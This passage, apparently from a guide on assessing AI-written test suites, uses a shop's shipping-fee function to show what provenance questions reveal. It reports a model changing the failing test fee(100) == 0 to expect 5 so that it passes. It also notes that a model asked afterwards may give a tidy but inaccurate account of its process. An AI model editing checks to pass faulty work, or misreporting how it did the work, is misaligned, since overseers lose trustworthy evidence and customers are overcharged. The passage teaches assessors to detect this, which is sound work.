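Most assessors will receive a finished suite and no contract. They can still ask how the team produced it. Suppose a model wrote `fee` from the shop's rule and then wrote the tests in the same conversation. The suite contains `fee(150) == 0`, `fee(50) == 5` and `fee(100) == 5`. All three tests pass, with full branch coverage and a mutation score of 80%. The fuzz harness that divides a byte by 201 and keeps the remainder has found no crashes. An honest record would look like this:

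| Question | Answer for the shipping fee | What the assessor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| What had the test writer seen? | The rule and the finished code | It may have copied expected results from the code |
| What happened to failing tests? | `fee(100) == 0` failed, and the model changed the 0 to 5 | Someone must compare both values with the rule |
| Who wrote the mutants? | A rule-based tool, starting from the current code | The score shows sensitivity to changes, not correct expected results |
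| Which inputs can the harness not produce? | Totals below 0 or above 200, and fractions of a euro | The fuzzer has not tried refunds, large orders or most real prices |
| Where did each oracle come from? | The rule supports the results for 150 and 50, but nothing supports the 5 for 100. The fuzzer checks only for crashes | The suite has one unsupported result, and fuzzing says nothing about the fees |
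| Which parts share a model or a specification? | One model wrote the code, tests and harness, all from one written rule | Nobody has checked the model's reading of the rule, or the rule itself |

The second row is enough to expose the fault, since the rule plainly requires 0. The fifth row would also expose it, even if nobody had kept the failing test. The other answers limit what the assessor can conclude from the passing results. Before any repair, the assessor can accept that orders of 150 and 50 euros get the right fee and that no whole-euro total from 0 to 200 crashes the function.

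Teams should collect these answers as they work. A tool can save prompts, original tests and failures automatically, but they may be impossible to reconstruct a month later. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute, because it may produce a tidy account of a process it no longer has access to. The assessor should ask for the logs and check a few of the answers against them.

If no record exists, the assessor can treat the missing answers as unverified and recover some of the evidence. The assessor can use a fresh AI session to write expected results from the rule alone, for the same inputs as the existing tests, and check any differences between the new and existing results against the rule. The assessor can also read the harness's code and list its limits. Neither step shows which tests the team discarded.

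### How much to demand

Tests should be checked more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm. If 200 orders a year come to exactly 100 euros, the shipping fault overcharges customers by a total of 1,000 euros a year. That justifies spending a minute comparing three assertions with one sentence, but hardly a separate verification team. If the same comparison operator decided when a pump should stop giving a patient a drug, it would be reasonable to add a second reader, a second source for the requirement and perhaps a proof.

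Sion and April likewise suggest demanding less for a formatting tool, where example-based tests may be enough, than for access control. Running an extra model often takes less effort than the human work involved. People have to approve the claims, settle ambiguous requirements and investigate false alarms, and this work grows with the number of tests.

For large suites of moderate importance, an assessor can read a random sample. If a share *p* of the expected results is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests include at least one of them is about

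1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of the tests in a suite are wrong, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong test. If 2% are wrong, the sample needs 149 tests for the same chance. The calculation assumes that the suite is much larger than the sample and that the reader recognises a wrong result when they see it. A sample also can't reveal a missing test, so the reader should also check that each requirement has a test. For safety-related work, a sample would fall short of the full verification that EASA describes.

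A text from the National Academies Press recommends wider independent checking, whatever it costs, when an undiscovered error would be expensive, especially if the software changes are large and the deadline is critical. It warns that managers under those conditions often cut the checking instead. Coding agents make large changes quick to produce, so assessors can expect pressure to cut checking more often. One response is to approve the software for fewer uses. Once someone has corrected the comparison and the tests at 99.99 and 100.00 pass, the shop could release `fee` for ordinary orders and have a person handle refunds until it has decided what they should cost.
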